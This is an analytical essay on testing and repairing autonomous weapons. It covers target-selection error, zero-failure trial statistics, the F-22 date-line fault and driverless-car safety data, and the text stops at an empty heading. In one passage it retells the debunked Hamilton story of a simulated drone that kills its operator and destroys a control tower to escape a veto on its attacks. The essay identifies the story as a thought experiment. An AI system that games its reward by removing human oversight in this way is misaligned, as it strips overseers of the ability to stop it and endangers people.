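# Reliability of autonomous weapons through field testing and iterative repair

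## What reliability means for a weapon that selects its own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Warships have carried such guns since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, and armed forces are now investing in autonomous weapons that attack more kinds of target in more environments. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether repeated testing and repair can make these weapons reliable, as it has many other machines. Part of the disagreement is over the word "reliable", which can describe a weapon's motor, its aim or its selection of targets. A commander can't infer from a high reliability figure for the motor that the weapon selects targets reliably.

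### The range of autonomous weapons

The definition above follows *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also explains how the weapons work. Sensors measure such things as heat, movement, shape or radar signals, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the infrared signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object will set it off. A weapon can be simple and need not use artificial intelligence to meet the definition. The ICRC includes landmines,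 though the American directive leaves mines out of its scope.

The best-known example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to shoot down missiles close to a ship. According to Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the kill with no operator input during the cycle. A human supervisor can usually still cancel or suspend an attack by this type of gun. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon in use since the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until its sensors detect a radar transmitter to attack.

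A drone that completes its attack after losing its radio link is a harder case. Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* describes earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600. A human pilot flew the drone and picked the target, and the guidance system could then pursue that target even if the link failed. Neither the ICRC nor the Pentagon would count this as an autonomous weapon, since a person had already selected the target. Ukrainian intelligence describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets without an operator. The two drones may look much the same to someone on the ground. Both need to stay on the chosen vehicle, but the V2U's software must also choose the right one.

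Even in the V2U's case, "selects its own targets" can overstate what the weapon decides. Sari points out that people are usually assumed to choose the category, say enemy armoured vehicles, and the machine to find particular members of it. The reliability of target selection depends mostly on how well the machine finds those members, but also on whether the people who wrote the target profile described the category properly.

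### From sensor to detonation

*Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British weapons policy organisation Article 36, reduces the process to three steps: sensors acquire data, algorithms classify it against target profiles, and actuators apply force without a human first evaluating the data. The software does several jobs in sequence, which an imaginary loitering munition that hunts for tanks with a camera can illustrate.

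In the sensing step, the camera delivers a grid of brightness values many times a second, and software picks out regions that may contain an object. Classification assigns each region to a category such as tank, lorry, bus or background, usually with a score between 0 and 1. Tracking follows each object from frame to frame and predicts where it will be next, so that the munition does not switch to a neighbouring vehicle. The decision step then checks that the score for "tank" exceeds a set threshold, that the vehicle is inside the permitted area, and that the permitted time has not run out. If every condition holds, the firing step commits the munition to its dive and arms the fuse.

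Programmers can write some of these steps by hand. Air defence systems already in service generally run on simple rules throughout. One such rule might treat any radar return as a threat if it approaches above a certain speed on a collision course with the ship. Nobody has managed to write comparable rules for telling a tank from a bus in a photograph, under netting and from every angle. Engineers therefore train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights, on labelled pictures until its outputs match the labels. In a munition like the imaginary one, the classifier would be trained this way, while tracking, the decision rules and the firing sequence could be hand-written.

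The difference between traditional code and a trained network matters when something goes wrong. The logic of traditional code serves as its own explanation, as Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) note in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, a survey from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit research body. An engineer can trace that logic from input to output. A trained network has no procedural logic to trace, and its behaviour depends heavily on its training data, which must be correctly labelled and represent what the system will meet in use.

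The threshold in the decision step is a single hand-written number, but it controls how the learned part behaves in practice. If the designers raise it from 0.6 to 0.9, the munition will attack fewer buses but also ignore more tanks. Unless the classifier separates buses from tanks perfectly, no threshold eliminates both errors.

Mistakes also carry through to later stages. If the classifier labels a bus as a tank, the munition may destroy the bus even though the tracker, decision rules and fuse all meet their specifications. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that a tester who sees only the wrong response cannot tell whether the fault lay in the sensor, in how the system perceived the object, in how it reasoned about it or in how it selected an action.

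### Reliability and the terms around it

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required of it, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. A reliability figure means little if any of these is left out. For example, if a gun mount breaks down at random, on average once in 500 hours of running, its chance of running for *t* hours without a breakdown is e^(−t/500), or about 95% for one day and about 24% for 30 days. A munition flies only once, so the reliability of its motor and airframe is naturally measured per launch, while a classifier's is measured per object examined.

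Safety differs from reliability because it concerns harm rather than performance. A munition that never detonates is quite safe for bystanders but fails every time. The American directive specifies that minimising failures does not mean getting risk as low as possible by never engaging. A munition can also be reliable but unsafe, for example if its target profile covers farm tractors and it attacks one as its designers specified.

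Predictability is how well users can foresee what the weapon will do in a given situation. A classifier that always labels one model of civilian lorry as a missile launcher is predictable once users know about the error, but it is unreliable wherever people drive that lorry. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those stated, for instance in fog or when an enemy sets out decoys. A munition could select targets correctly 99 times in 100 on a clear range but 60 times in 100 against painted plywood decoys. The ICRC argues that hacking, spoofing, countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with other systems make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

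None of these definitions specifies how high the probability must be. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller call this required probability the tolerance level.

To engineers, a fault is a defect in the design, code, training data or hardware that can cause a failure, and a failure is an occasion when the system does not do what is required of it. If someone labels ambulances as troop carriers in a batch of training pictures, the mislabelled batch is a fault. It may have no effect for years, until the munition flies over an ambulance. The American directive lists human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure, so a weapon can fail even if it was built exactly as designed.

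Verification tests whether a system meets its specification, while validation tests whether the specified behaviour is what users need in real conditions. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes them as the ability to meet system requirements and the ability to operate as intended. Suppose the specification requires 95% correct classification on a fixed library of images, and the classifier achieves 96%. It passes verification, but if the library contains no school buses and the munition will fly over towns, it should fail validation.

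Testing has a similar division. During design, engineers use developmental testing to look for faults and check specifications. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions to show whether it does its military job. Which conditions are realistic depends on the operational profile, the range of situations a system will meet in use and how often each occurs. For the tank-hunting munition, the profile would cover terrain, weather, enemy deception and the mixture of vehicles on the roads.

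### A munition that is "99% reliable"

Suppose a munition launches and flies correctly 99 times in 100, but its classifier misidentifies 5 of every 100 objects. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 99% reliable, but that figure would cover only the motor, airframe and navigation, not the munition's choice of target.

The 5% figure combines two kinds of error, passing over tanks and attacking civilian vehicles, and their rates may differ. For simplicity, assume that both rates are 5% and that the munition attacks the first object it classifies as a tank. If errors are independent and the munition examines *n* protected objects (things the laws of war forbid attacking, such as buses and ambulances) before it reaches a real tank, the chance that a launch ends in a wrongful attack is 0.99 × (1 − 0.95^n).

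The same munition's chance of making a wrongful attack changes with its operational profile. Over empty desert, *n* is zero and so is the chance. With one protected object on the way, 100 launches produce about 5 wrongful attacks. With ten objects they produce about 40, and with twenty about 64.

Raising flight reliability from 99% to 99.9% slightly increases wrongful attacks in the ten-object case, from 39.7 to 40.1 per hundred launches, because more munitions arrive. Halving the classification error to 2.5% reduces the figure to about 22. Keeping the original classifier but sending the munition only where it will meet a single protected object reduces it to 5. Restricting where the weapon is used can therefore prevent more wrongful attacks than a large improvement in the software. Armed forces already do something close to this. According to the ICRC, they use most autonomous weapons only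 where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out.

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to share failure modes and may fail all at once across a force. If the buses in one town resemble the troop carriers in the training images, nearly every munition sent there may attack a bus, while the same model flies for months elsewhere without an error. An error rate averaged over both places would not be accurate for either.

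Mechanical reliability can be extremely high. Sparrow and colleagues report that before armed forces field a system containing explosives, analyses typically put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. These analyses cover malfunctions of the explosive, but not a correct detonation on the wrong vehicle.

### Why wrong engagements are hard to count

All these calculations assume that someone can count the errors. Crashes are fairly easy to count. The signal stops, the target is untouched and there may be a wreck, so the unit that launched the munition usually knows it has lost one.

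A wrongful attack can leave the same record as a successful one: an object classified as a tank, a score above the threshold, and a detonation. Apart from the software's own label, the log has no evidence of what the object was. On a test range, engineers can check each classification because they placed every vehicle themselves. In war, someone has to use wreckage, satellite images or witnesses to establish what the munition hit, often on enemy-held ground.

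Physical identification may not establish whether a person was a lawful target either, because that can depend on the person's intent and on the moment. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps legal protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the act lasts. The American directive defines an "unintended engagement" partly by what commanders and operators meant to attack, so an investigator using that definition must also find out what they intended.

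Such inquiries take effort even when the attacker is a major military power. The Pentagon announced one after a strike on an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The article does not attribute that strike to an autonomous weapon. When one may have been involved, investigators must also find out whether a person or the software selected the target. A 2021 United Nations report described an attack by Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones on retreating forces in Libya. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drones had operated autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

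Missed targets are even harder to count. A munition that classifies a tank as a lorry flies on, and nobody learns that it examined the tank unless someone saves and checks the images. Field figures therefore cover only the errors that someone looked for and could attribute, out of an unknown total.

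## The argument that testing and repair can make military robots reliable

According to the test-and-repair argument, engineers can make autonomous weapons reliable enough to use by testing them repeatedly, diagnosing each failure and repairing it, as they do with most machines. Wrongful attacks are hard to count in war, so there is good reason to look for them beforehand on test ranges, where engineers know what every object is. The argument needs a fuller defence for weapons, because an error missed in testing may kill someone.

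### The first-generation problem

In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) give an early version of the argument in response to what they call the first-generation problem, which is that people will not know exactly which errors autonomous robots make until the robots have made them. Early faults in Internet software do little harm and developers can patch them, but an early fault in an armed robot may kill people.

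Part of the problem is circularity. Lin and colleagues ask how anyone could decide that a robot's risk is acceptable. They settle on an objective standard that requires evidence or expert testimony, rather than relying on the judgment of individual soldiers or on what a reasonable member of the community would think. But evidence about a new robot's errors seems to require that somebody has already suffered from them, so a commander has to send the robot out to get the evidence that would justify sending it. A kill switch does not help much, since the operator would press it only after something had gone wrong.

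Armed forces already test their robots, but Lin and colleagues doubt that testing is enough to certify a robot as free of errors. Battlefields are less orderly than test ranges, and a robot's program may have millions of lines of code, whose parts can interact in ways nobody tested. Software companies let outsiders use a product before its launch, yet customers still find new errors afterwards. Congress had called for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015, and Lin and colleagues feared that such deadlines would rush badly designed robots into service.

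### Testing in stages

Their solution is to collect the first evidence in artificial environments without people, where the robot can't hurt anyone. Developers would put the robot through a long series of realistic, varied and increasingly difficult tests before letting it near civilians. If it could not pass them, deploying it might be immoral.

Developers of the imaginary munition that hunts tanks with a camera might start by testing it on recorded images, then fly it without a warhead over an unoccupied range where they have parked tanks, lorries and buses. Later flights could add smoke, netting, decoys and remotely driven traffic. After each flight, they would compare what the munition tried to attack with what they had put there, correct the software and fly again.

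Lin and colleagues also propose releasing combat robots gradually. Commanders could first confine them to "kill boxes", zones of heavy fighting that commanders presume civilians have fled, and use these as training grounds. The robots could begin by attacking only weapons or other machines, or use only non-lethal force until they had proved reliable.

Lin and colleagues would permit deployment once testing indicated that a robot's mistakes were on average no worse than a typical soldier's, a moral threshold that needs its own defence. They concede that testing could never guarantee that robots "would not make horrible mistakes" in the confusion of war, and could at best give people rational confidence that robots would make fewer mistakes than humans in similar situations.

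Given this concession, one terrible error in the field would not show that the testing had failed, just as one crash does not show that airliners are unsafe. The concession also makes the argument harder to check, because someone would have to count the errors of both robots and soldiers over many comparable missions to show that the robots were worse.

### Failures found before anyone is hurt

Robots will fail many times during such a series. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that the tests are meant to expose these failures. Wood, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, was responding to a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told at a conference in London. In the story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying enemy air defences. Its operator could veto attacks, so the drone killed the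 operator. When it was told not to do that, it destroyed the control tower that relayed the veto.

The simulation never took place. An Air Force spokesperson denied that it had in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). The fact-checking site PolitiFact quotes a correction in which the Royal Aeronautical Society said Hamilton had misspoken and was describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

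Wood thinks that if the story had been true, the simulation would have served its purpose. The drone would have failed the review required by the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and its developers would have learned of a dangerous fault before it could harm anyone. They could then have tried to remove the fault, or abandoned the project if they could neither remove it nor adequately reduce the risk. Hamilton's invented drone also illustrates a difficulty with this approach. The ban on killing the operator left the scoring unchanged, so the drone still gained by getting rid of the veto.

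Wood also argues that if every published failure brings calls to cancel a weapon, its developers have a reason to show fewer errors, but the pressure does not make them better engineers. They can choose easier tests, leave awkward results out of their reports, or keep the weapon away from conditions in which they know it fails. The fault then remains in the weapon and appears when a military uses it in those conditions during a war.

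This seems right, but Wood's example of concealment is imaginary, and he cites no developer who hid a fault because of public criticism. A company that wants to sell a weapon has a motive to hide faults even if no campaigners criticize it. Wood also accepts that harsh criticism is sometimes merited, especially when developers let failures persist in deployed systems. His argument therefore supports protecting testers who report failures, but it does not require the public to trust results it cannot see.

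### The F-22 at the date line

Wood's real example is a failure of the F-22, an American stealth fighter. On 10 February 2007, six F-22s left Hawaii for Japan on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. As they crossed the International Date Line, a computer fault crippled their navigation and hindered communications, according to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007). Several pilots tried and failed to restart the systems, so the jets followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. Engineers found the fault within hours. Time magazine reports that Lockheed Martin, the main manufacturer, had a software patch within 48 hours, and that none of the jets' 1.7 million lines of code handled crossing the date line.

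The jets were flying west, so the calendar jumped forward. Wood mistakenly says they were flying east and blames a sudden jump backwards in time. The date may not have mattered, though. According to iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash*, the trigger seems to have been the change in longitude from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east. If a program stores western longitudes as negative numbers, this small change is calculated as almost 360 degrees. The Air Force declined to specify the cause.

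The case is impressive evidence that engineers can diagnose and repair a fault quickly, but it is less encouraging about testing. The fault went undetected during the F-22's development and appeared on an operational deployment. An Air Force colonel remarked afterwards that the real trial comes when pilots fly the aircraft. Johnson (2007), in *Raptors arrive at Kadena*, an Air Force press report, quotes the squadron's commander making a similar point: "Every time we fly this jet we learn something new." A simulated flight across the International Date Line might well have exposed the fault on the ground, but only if someone had thought to run one.

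The pilots also knew at once that their navigation had failed. A munition whose classifier began to label buses as tanks when it crossed the same line would give no such warning.

### One repair for every unit

The Honolulu Advertiser reports that the Air Force applied the fix to roughly 87 jets, though only six had turned back. The ability to copy a fix may be the greatest advantage machines have over soldiers in learning from mistakes. Engineers can copy a corrected program exactly into every unit with the same hardware, and units built later will include the correction from the start.

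Retraining soldiers has no such effect. To teach a thousand soldiers a new ambulance marking, instructors must reach each of them. Some will forget it, or overlook it when frightened, and their replacements will have to learn it too. Lin and colleagues cite a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which nearly a third of soldiers and marines said they had faced ethical situations where they did not know how to respond, although they had received ethical training. A later survey by the same office had similar results. These answers suggest that training works unevenly, though they do not measure how often soldiers attack the wrong people.

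Copying a repair has also become faster. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense, the US Navy now sends software updates over the air to combat systems on its ships, including radar, sonar and weapons. These updates used to have to wait for a maintenance period and a formal test, and could take years to arrive.

Copying a repair to every robot also copies any mistake in it. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, a paper on American military software, warns that a single update could cause cascading failure. The advantage of copying repairs therefore depends on checking each one first and installing it in a few robots before the rest.

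### Narrow weapons and a shortage of wars

Marks (2020) gives the argument more qualified support in *The Case for Killer Robots*. He is an electrical engineer who wants the United States to develop autonomous weapons, but he calls testability a major problem for them. He thinks the problem is manageable when a weapon has a narrow task. A landmine explodes under pressure, so its makers need few tests to learn what it will do. But as a weapon becomes more complex, the number of situations to consider can grow exponentially.

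Suppose a weapon has five functions, each of which can meet ten kinds of situation. If operators use one function at a time, testers have 50 cases to try. If all five run together and affect one another, testers have 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations to try. Marks therefore recommends that weapons with several missions keep their subtasks separate. He cites the Aegis Combat System, a naval weapons system whose human operators choose among many narrow actions.

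Marks also compares weapons with self-driving cars. Developers can test a car on the highways where it will later drive, and highways change little. Few wars are available for testing weapons, so war games, field tests and simulations "must suffice", in his words. But the lack of better tests is not evidence that these are good enough. Marks acknowledges that nobody can anticipate every contingency for a complex system, and that an intelligent enemy will search for the ones the designers missed.

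### The premises of the argument

Put together, the case for testing and repair has four premises:

1. Tests bring out the failures that matter.
2. Test results carry over to war.
3. Engineers can repair a diagnosed failure without creating others.
4. The failure rate that remains is acceptable, and so is the harm done while learning.

If all four are true, testing and repair can make autonomous weapons reliable enough to use.

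Premise 1 covers only faults "that matter", so tests can miss a fault that makes a munition waste fuel, or one that would cause a wrongful attack once in a billion flights, without damaging the argument. But for a serious fault, a test must trigger the failure, somebody must notice it, and the developers must report it. The F-22's tests evidently failed to trigger the date-line fault. Wood's worry about incentives concerns reporting.

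Even if testers find every failure that occurs on their range, the weapon may fail in other ways, or much more often, when an enemy tries to deceive it. This is why premise 2 is separate. Lin and colleagues' demand for realism and Marks's preference for narrow tasks are both meant to make that premise true. Commanders can also help by using the weapon only in places that resemble the range, but the argument then justifies a more limited use than its supporters may have wanted.

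Premise 3 is too strong as stated. Programmers sometimes introduce one fault while repairing another, but the argument can still hold if repairs, over many rounds, remove more harm than they introduce. Marks gives an example of a successful repair. German submarines in the Second World War fired torpedoes that steered towards engine noise, and a torpedo could turn round and home in on the submarine that had launched it. Crews began to switch off their engines after firing. Later torpedoes kept their acoustic sensor inactive until they were far enough away. Marks calls this a "Band-Aid fix" and warns that other glitches may soon follow. The cause of this fault was easy to understand, and engineers could state the correction as one rule, but errors in a trained neural network are harder to trace.

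Premise 4 contains two moral judgments, and someone could accept one without the other. A robot might make many more mistakes than soldiers at first and eventually make fewer. Tests can shorten the early period, but they cannot determine whether the people harmed during it were exposed to a fair risk.

### Trials that exclude people

One objection to the staged proposal concerns premises 1 and 2 together. Trials in human-free environments protect people from the robot, but they cannot reveal errors that arise only when people are present. A robot may recognise every parked vehicle on a range and still attack a man who raises his hands while holding a telephone. Lin and colleagues mention a girl who runs towards a robot while chasing a ball, and a child who points an ice cream cone at one. No number of successful trials on an empty range would show how the robot would behave towards such children.

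Suppose 20 of every 1,000 encounters in a war involve someone trying to surrender, and a robot wrongly attacks half of these people. It will make 10 wrongful attacks per 1,000 encounters. Trials without people will not reveal this error, however long they last.

Defenders of testing can reply that trials can include people as long as the robot is harmless. Engineers can disconnect the firing step and let the rest of the software run while actors surrender, carry the wounded, or walk about with telephones and tools. The robot records each decision to fire. Heated mannequins can replace the actors where a disarmed robot might still run someone over. In simulation, developers can repeat the same surrender thousands of times with different clothing, lighting and gestures.

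These methods would close much of the gap for errors in judging appearance, such as mistaking a telephone for a pistol, but they do less for errors in judging behaviour. An actor follows a script and knows that the robot is disarmed, whereas a frightened person may run, freeze, hide behind a child or approach the machine to plead with it. A simulated crowd can behave only in ways that its programmers thought of or their data contained.

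In the surrender example, suppose trials with actors lead to a repair, and the robot then attacks only one in ten people who surrender as the actors did. The testers will predict 2 wrongful attacks per 1,000 encounters. If half the real surrenders look different and the robot still attacks half of those people, the true figure will be 6. The repair has prevented 4 of every 10 wrongful attacks, a substantial gain, but the testers believe it has prevented 8.

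Armed forces could learn more by running the targeting software on piloted drones in an actual war, without connecting it to the weapons, and comparing its choices with the crews'. This would expose the software to real civilians and real deception. It would not show how the software performs when people are reacting to a robot that is attacking them, and the crews' choices could also be wrong.

Some forms of gradual release help more than others. A robot limited to non-lethal force can work among real people, and its mistakes will usually do less damage. Using a robot that attacks only weapons will show whether it confuses them with tools or toys. Kill boxes provide much less evidence of whether a robot can recognise civilians, because commanders choose these zones on the presumption that civilians have left. A robot could operate in them for years and build an excellent record without having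 to recognise a civilian. If a civilian has stayed behind, the robot's first encounter with one may also be its first wrongful killing. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they write that armed forces may "paradoxically need to use the first deaths" to find out how large the risk is.

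## What a series of tests can prove about behaviour in war

Commanders need to know how much a robot's record of years without a wrongful attack proves. Statisticians can calculate this for a series of trials. A few hundred successful trials will support a modest claim, such as a failure rate below 1%. Demonstrating the rates that aviation authorities demand of flight software through trials would take far longer than a human lifetime. Both results assume that the trials resemble the weapon's missions, and in war they may not.

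### Trials without a failure

Let *p* be the probability that the imaginary tank-hunting munition attacks the wrong object on a flight. Its chance of completing *n* independent flights without such an attack is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the munition has a 37% chance of completing 100 flights without attacking the wrong object, so 100 successes are weak evidence that *p* is below 1%.

Engineers often ask for 95% confidence. They fly enough trials that a munition at or above the limit would get through all of them at most one time in twenty:

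(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show that the failure probability is below 1%, the engineers need 299 flights without a failure, and for 0.1% they need 2,995. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answers, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A limit of one in a million, a typical standard for malfunctions of explosives, would take about 3 million flights.

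If the munition fails once, the engineers need a longer series. They must add the chance that a bad munition would fail exactly once, np(1 − p)^(n−1), to the chance that it would not fail at all, and keep the total below 0.05. For the 1% limit, the number of flights rises from 299 to 473.

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
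|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The engineers should decide before they start how many failures they will allow. If they plan 299 flights with no failures allowed, but extend the series to 473 and allow one failure when one occurs, a munition that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. Each further extension raises that chance.

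Weapons that meet the requirement can also fail the test. A munition with a true failure probability of 0.5%, half the permitted figure, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. Even a munition with a tenth of the permitted failure probability will fail at least once in about a quarter of such series. Manufacturers therefore have to build a weapon much more reliable than the standard requires, or pay for a longer series that allows some failures.

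This kind of proof is feasible for modest limits. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore thinks the number is worth having where engineers can get it, because it helps show they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A few hundred disarmed flights over a range full of different vehicles would be expensive, but a large weapons programme could probably afford them.

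### What the calculation assumes

The formula requires independent trials. Flying the munition 300 times past the same parked bus on one sunny afternoon would be closer to one trial than to 300. If the team makes 300 flights over ten days and the weather does not change within a day, it has tried only ten samples of weather. Ten independent successes rule out only failure probabilities above 26%.

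The system must also stay unchanged, because flights made with an earlier version of the software are evidence about that version.

Finally, the engineers must draw the trials from the operational profile. If a tenth of real missions will take place in fog, about a tenth of the trials should too, and the engineers must not leave out missions because they are hard to stage. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, require the same of software tests in general. They knew of no method for using results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

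### Very low failure rates

The best-known calculations for very low failure rates come from aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written by two NASA engineers, examines whether testing can establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. The usual requirement for such software was a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.

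They modelled a program as receiving K inputs per hour, with the same small chance p of failing on each. Its chance of failing within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), the same formula as for the munition's flights, with inputs in place of flights. If a program has one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers could expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

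Target selection may not need to meet an airliner's standard. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because armed forces accept more risk from faults in return for sophisticated technology that protects them from the enemy. But the acceptable error rate also depends on how many decisions the weapons make. If a force's munitions encounter 100,000 buses, ambulances and other protected objects during a war and misclassify 0.1% of them as targets, they will make 100 wrongful attacks. Reducing the expected number to one requires an error rate of one in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 trials without an error.

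Butler and Finelli also consider speeding up the tests. If a program receives only one input a day in use but testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. This did not help with flight control software, which typically receives ten or more inputs a second. Faster testing suits the munition's classifier better, because engineers can show it recorded pictures much faster than it would meet vehicles in flight. However, Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program. For the classifier, someone has to know what every object in the pictures was. Replaying pictures also doesn't test the rest of the munition.

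Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from the observer's side. They ask how confident someone should be about a program's future after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). The observer does not know λ and so has to average over all the rates it could have, giving more weight to low rates because a long run without failures is more likely under them. For an observer who knew nothing about the program beforehand, the average comes to

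t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should expect even odds of another 1,000. The chance of no failure is 91% over the next 100 hours and 9% over the next 10,000.

Engineers usually know something about a machine before testing it, and this knowledge can raise these odds. They may have analysed the design or built similar machines that worked. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but find that confidence must then come almost entirely from the prior knowledge, not the test. If the requirement is an even chance of running a million hours, and the test lasts only 1,000, the observer must essentially believe before the test that the machine meets the requirement. A manufacturer's past successes don't justify so strong a belief. If its methods have succeeded in all n earlier projects and the observer had no other information,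 the chance of success in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for the first robots of a new kind.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the closest civilian comparison, because they also must recognise people and vehicles in places their designers do not control. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to miles. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

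That is the easy case, because it assumes nothing goes wrong. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. Showing that they were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take more than 11 billion miles. If they were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing a 20% improvement in the injury rate would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the cars' safety by test driving alone before selling them, at least for deaths.

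Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has driven about as far as the simplest calculation required. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21. At these rates, Waymo's cars would have had about three serious crashes over that distance, and human drivers nearly 60.

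The cars were involved in a fatal crash while covering that distance. An Arizona news article, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, found it in federal crash records for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck the rider and drove off. It is debatable whether this was a failure of the driverless car. If it counts as one, the distance required rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national death rate also includes deaths on fast rural roads and motorways, where Waymo has done little of its driving. The evidence on deaths is therefore still incomplete, but the evidence on injuries is strong, partly because the improvement was much larger than 20%.

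Most of these figures come from Waymo, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes some limits to the comparison. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average includes people who were drunk, tired or distracted.

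One criticism of Kalra and Paddock's calculation is that it leaves out everything about a car except its mileage. A contributor to a system safety mailing list argues, in the message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that nobody would develop such a car without abundant precautions, so the useful question is how much the test driving adds to the developers' existing confidence. The correction is fair, but the contributor still values the simpler calculation as a check on overoptimistic claims.

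The record of driverless cars supports the test-and-repair argument in one respect, because a complex machine working among people has achieved a low injury rate and its makers have demonstrated it. However, they could demonstrate it only by driving hundreds of millions of miles among the public. Kalra and Paddock had expected that pilot projects on public roads might be an essential step, and the equivalent step for a weapon would be to use it in a war.

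### Why weapons produce less evidence

Armed forces collect evidence more slowly than a taxi fleet that drives every day, because each munition flies only once and most armed forces rarely fight. An army that launched ten munitions a week would need almost six years to reach 2,995 launches, and by then its engineers would probably have changed the software and its enemy would have changed vehicles.

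It is also harder to tell whether a weapon has failed than whether a car has, because many wrongful attacks in war may never come to light. A car crash usually leaves damage and witnesses, and American companies have to report crashes of driverless cars to a federal agency. Researchers still had to interpret those reports. ConsumerAffairs reports that the Insurance Institute judged only 22% of 736 reported crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to have told the police.

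Undiscovered errors weaken the proof by a calculable amount. If p is the true rate of wrongful attacks per launch and investigators discover each one with probability d, the chance that a launch produces a known error is d × p. A record of 299 launches with no known error then supports only the claim that d × p is below 1%. The true rate could be as high as 2% if investigators discover half of the errors, and 10% if they discover a tenth. These figures assume that investigators miss errors at random, but they are more likely to miss those on ground they cannot reach.

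The comparison with soldiers that Lin and colleagues propose needs still more engagements. If soldiers attacked the wrong target in 1% of engagements and a robot did so in 0.8%, a force would need about 12,400 robot engagements to have an 80% chance of showing that the robot was better, by the method that Kalra and Paddock used for cars. It would also have to know the outcome of every engagement. It would need even more engagements if it had to estimate the soldiers' error rate, which this calculation treats as known exactly.

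### Ten conditions with five values each

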